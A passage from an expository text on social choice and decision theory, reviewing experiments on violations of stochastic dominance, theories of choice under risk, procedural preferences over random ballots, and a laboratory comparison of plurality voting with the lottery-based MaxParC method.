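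Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, repeated the test with pounds and with 20 lottery tickets in place of probabilities. They recruited 1,309 people online for their first experiment and analysed the choices of 1,072. When the better gamble had 18 tickets for £96, one for £14 and one for £12, and the worse had 17 for £96, one for £90 and two for £12, 68% chose the worse. Another group saw the same gambles with the tickets lined up:

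| Number of tickets | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | £96 | £96 | £14 | £12 |
| Worse gamble | £96 | £90 | £12 | £12 |

In this form, only 18% chose the worse gamble.

Training reduced violations only modestly. In the training, participants switched between the two displays at least six times and then chose again. About 24% moved from the worse gamble to the better one, but 13% moved the other way. In a second experiment with 1,998 people, training again reduced violations by about 11 percentage points compared with a control group that had a short pause instead.

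The second experiment also tested whether people knowingly choose the worse gamble. In one group, 305 of 395 people chose it before training, and 294 of those 305 also said it was more likely to give the better result. They were mistaken, because if one ticket is drawn independently from each gamble, the better gamble gives the higher prize 14% of the time and the worse gamble 9%. Participants in another group could say they were indifferent, but only 17 of 401 did so before training. Most violations therefore seem to come from misjudging the gambles rather than deliberately rejecting dominance.

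### Which theories of choice respect dominance?

Expected utility theory can't explain these violations, because it uses only the total probability of each prize. Splitting a 0.1 chance of $12 into two 0.05 chances of $12 doesn't change a gamble's expected utility.

Rank-dependent utility allows people to distort probabilities but still respects dominance. It applies an increasing function *W*, with $W(0)=0$ and $W(1)=1$, to the running totals. If $P_k$ is again the chance of getting $x_k$ or better, the ladder sum for expected utility becomes

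$$u(x_m)+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\bigl(u(x_k)-u(x_{k+1})\bigr)\,W(P_k).$$

Since *W* is increasing, a dominating lottery still has at least as high a value as the one it dominates. Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) has the same form when all outcomes are gains, and it also respects dominance for losses.

An SD-Nash equilibrium in the strong sense therefore remains an equilibrium if voters distort probabilities in this way, but results that depend on strength of preference can change. Under expected utility, a supporter of *A* in the ten-voter example accepts the compromise *C* if $u(C)$ is above 0.6, the chance of *A* under random ballot. With the function *W* that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, she accepts it if $u(C)$ is above $W(0.6)$, which is about 0.47.

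The original 1979 version of prospect theory does not guarantee dominance, because it gives each probability its own decision weight $\pi(p)$. The weights of two small probabilities add up to more than the weight of their sum, so that $\pi(0.01)+\pi(0.06)>\pi(0.07)$. Gamble C has separate winning chances of 6% and 1%, while D has a single chance of 7%, so the theory can rank C above D. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people reject a dominated gamble outright if they notice the dominance, which explains why nobody chose A.

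Birnbaum and Navarrete designed their gambles to test models in which splitting a branch of a gamble increases its total weight. In one of these models, each of three prizes has a weight proportional to $p^{0.6}$ times 0.51 for the lowest prize, 0.33 for the middle one and 0.16 for the highest. The $12 and $14 prizes in the better gamble have a combined probability of 0.1 and receive 48% of the total weight. The $12 prize in the worse gamble also has a probability of 0.1 but receives only 39%. The model therefore values the worse gamble at over $6 more than the better one. Its parameters came from earlier research, so it predicted the violations in advance. Rank-dependent utility cannot produce them with any function *W*.

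Two nearly identical candidates could split a branch of a voting lottery in the same way. A voter who weighs branches like this might reject a dominating lottery because it divides a small risk between two bad candidates instead of giving it all to one.

### Voters who care about the procedure

Some people would reject a dominating lottery even if they understood it perfectly. In 1989, the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. Peter Diamond had made a similar objection in 1967 to using expected utility for social choices.

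The mother ranks the two children equally, so by SD she should be indifferent between all lotteries over them. If she slightly favours one child and still prefers the coin toss, she chooses a strictly dominated lottery. A voter who thinks the minority deserves a chance can likewise prefer random ballot to a certain win for her favourite.

Other voters may dislike leaving decisions to chance. SD allows someone who ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* to prefer a guaranteed *b* to a coin toss between *a* and *c*. But she violates SD if she prefers a guaranteed *b* to a lottery with a 2% chance of *a* and a 98% chance of *b*.

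*A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports, from its author's personal experience, not data, that most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship. One reason it gives is that voters can't check whether the draw was fair. This need not conflict with SD, because a voter who suspects that officials will discard an unwelcome draw and hold another doesn't believe the probabilities stated in the rules. The other reason is that voters don't want minorities to have a chance of winning. SD would predict this for members of a majority whose favourite would otherwise be certain to win.

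Defenders of SD can reply that the theorist has described the outcomes too coarsely. If the voter cares about the procedure, "*a* by vote" and "*a* by draw" are different outcomes. A fair-minded voter might have the ranking

*a* by draw ≻ *a* by vote ≻ *b* by draw ≻ *b* by vote.

A coin toss then gives her running totals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, while a certain win for *a* by vote gives her 0, 1, 1 and 1. The lotteries are incomparable, so she can prefer the coin toss without violating SD. With utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, for example, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.7 and the certain win 0.6.

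The reply weakens the theorems, because the proof for majority voting with random checks relies on SD ranking every pair of lotteries. SD does this when there are only two options, but not once each option can win in two ways. In the five-voter example, all five vote for *b* although three prefer *a*. Suppose the utility gap between the options is 1, and each supporter of *a* loses *d* whenever random ballot decides. If voter 1 alone switches to *a* and the checkers reject *b*, *a* wins with probability 1/5. Rejecting *b* is therefore worth $1/5-d$ to a supporter of *a*, while accepting it is worth 0. If *d* is above 1/5, even supporters of *a* will accept *b*. Voter 1 then gains nothing by switching, and the unanimous vote for *b* is an equilibrium again.

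The other drawback is that SD becomes harder to test. If a voter cares about how fair the draw was, "*a* from an even draw" is a different outcome from "*a* from a 60:40 draw", and two different lotteries may have no outcome in common. We can then infer little about her choice between them from her ranking of *a*, *b* and *c*. A theorist who redefines the outcomes after seeing what people choose can make almost any choice consistent with SD. The reply is more convincing if the theorist specifies in advance which features of the procedure matter.

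### Do people report sincerely when it is best for them?

Most laboratory evidence on truthful reporting comes from rules that assign objects to people. Under random serial dictatorship, which is strategyproof, people take turns in a random order, and each gets her favourite remaining object. Chen and Sonmez (2002) note that many American universities assign dormitory rooms by a version of this rule.

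Laboratory experiments on such assignment rules commonly report that 60–80% of participants submit their true rankings. Some of them may do so without understanding why they should. Experimenters usually tell participants how much each object is worth to them, so those who don't know what to do can copy that order.

The evidence on whether incentives cause the truth-telling is mixed. When participants ranked real goods, they were no more truthful under random serial dictatorship than under the Boston mechanism, which can reward a false ranking. But participants played their best strategy more often under random serial dictatorship than under another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles with random endowments. *Secure Implementation Experiments* also finds that people play their dominant strategy at clearly different rates under two strategyproof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria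 and one with a single equilibrium. The truth-telling rate under one strategyproof rule may therefore not hold under another.

This makes it hard to predict how people would use random ballot. Sincerity should be easier to recognise as the best choice than under a rule that needs a full ranking, because each voter gives only one name and every ballot affects the lottery. In *Flip a coin or vote?*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) asked each participant which of two decision rules she preferred for her group, then used a random dictator procedure to choose between them. That design relies on the incentive to answer sincerely, but it doesn't measure how many people respond to it.

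Dellis and Kröger (2024) ran a laboratory experiment on instant-runoff voting to test whether people vote sincerely when a rule is too complicated to manipulate. Complexity made strategic voting harder, but voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

A useful laboratory test of the random checks that Kirneva and Nuñez propose would start from a unanimous vote for the minority's option, then record how many people switch and whether the checkers reject that option. Nobody appears to have run such a test. The gamble experiments suggest that the last checker's choice should be easy, since she compares *b* for certain with a lottery that gives *a* some chance. The first voter to switch has a harder task, because she must predict what the checkers will do.

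### Plurality or MaxParC?

Heitzig and colleagues (2024) studied whether people want to use a voting rule that involves chance. Participants in their online experiment chose between plurality and MaxParC, the method in which a voter's approval of a compromise depends on how many others approve it. Because participants chose between voting methods rather than lotteries with stated probabilities, the experiment does not test SD. It also does not test whether they voted sincerely.

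Of 1,096 people who started, 420 failed an attention check and 60 did not finish, which left 616. They voted in groups of five, with new groups in each round, on how to divide points worth one cent each. Each round had five options. One was best for three of the five members, two were best for members of the minority, and two were compromises, one partial and one full. Participants used plurality for eight rounds and MaxParC for eight more, then chose a method for two final rounds.

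If all participants had been rational and self-interested, 44.8% would have chosen MaxParC. 32% actually did (95% confidence interval: 29% to 36%).

At the start, each participant received a random "advantage value", and those with higher values belonged to the majority more often. The analysis uses this value rather than majority membership, which could vary from round to round. Higher values strongly predicted a choice of plurality (standardised regression coefficient 1.04, *p* < 0.001). This fits self-interest, because a majority that votes together under plurality gets its favourite for certain, and no lottery can be better for its members. Under MaxParC, self-interested voters should all give the full compromise a positive rating, so that it wins.

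The reason fewer people chose MaxParC than predicted is less clear. Those who found it difficult were more likely to choose plurality, but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis also accounted for advantage, risk aversion and earnings in earlier rounds. Risk-averse people were more likely to choose MaxParC, although Heitzig and colleagues had expected them to prefer plurality. In an exploratory analysis, risk-averse people also rated the full compromise more highly. This counts against risk aversion as the explanation, though some participants may still have objected to making decisions by chance.

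People who had earned more under plurality than under MaxParC tended to choose plurality, even after the analysis accounted for their advantage values. Average earnings were similar, at 36.3 points under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC. However, computer players, which always played an equilibrium strategy, filled empty places in about 46% of plurality rounds and 53% of MaxParC rounds, so groups made up entirely of people might find compromises less often.

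More than 68% of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair, over twice the share who chose to use it.
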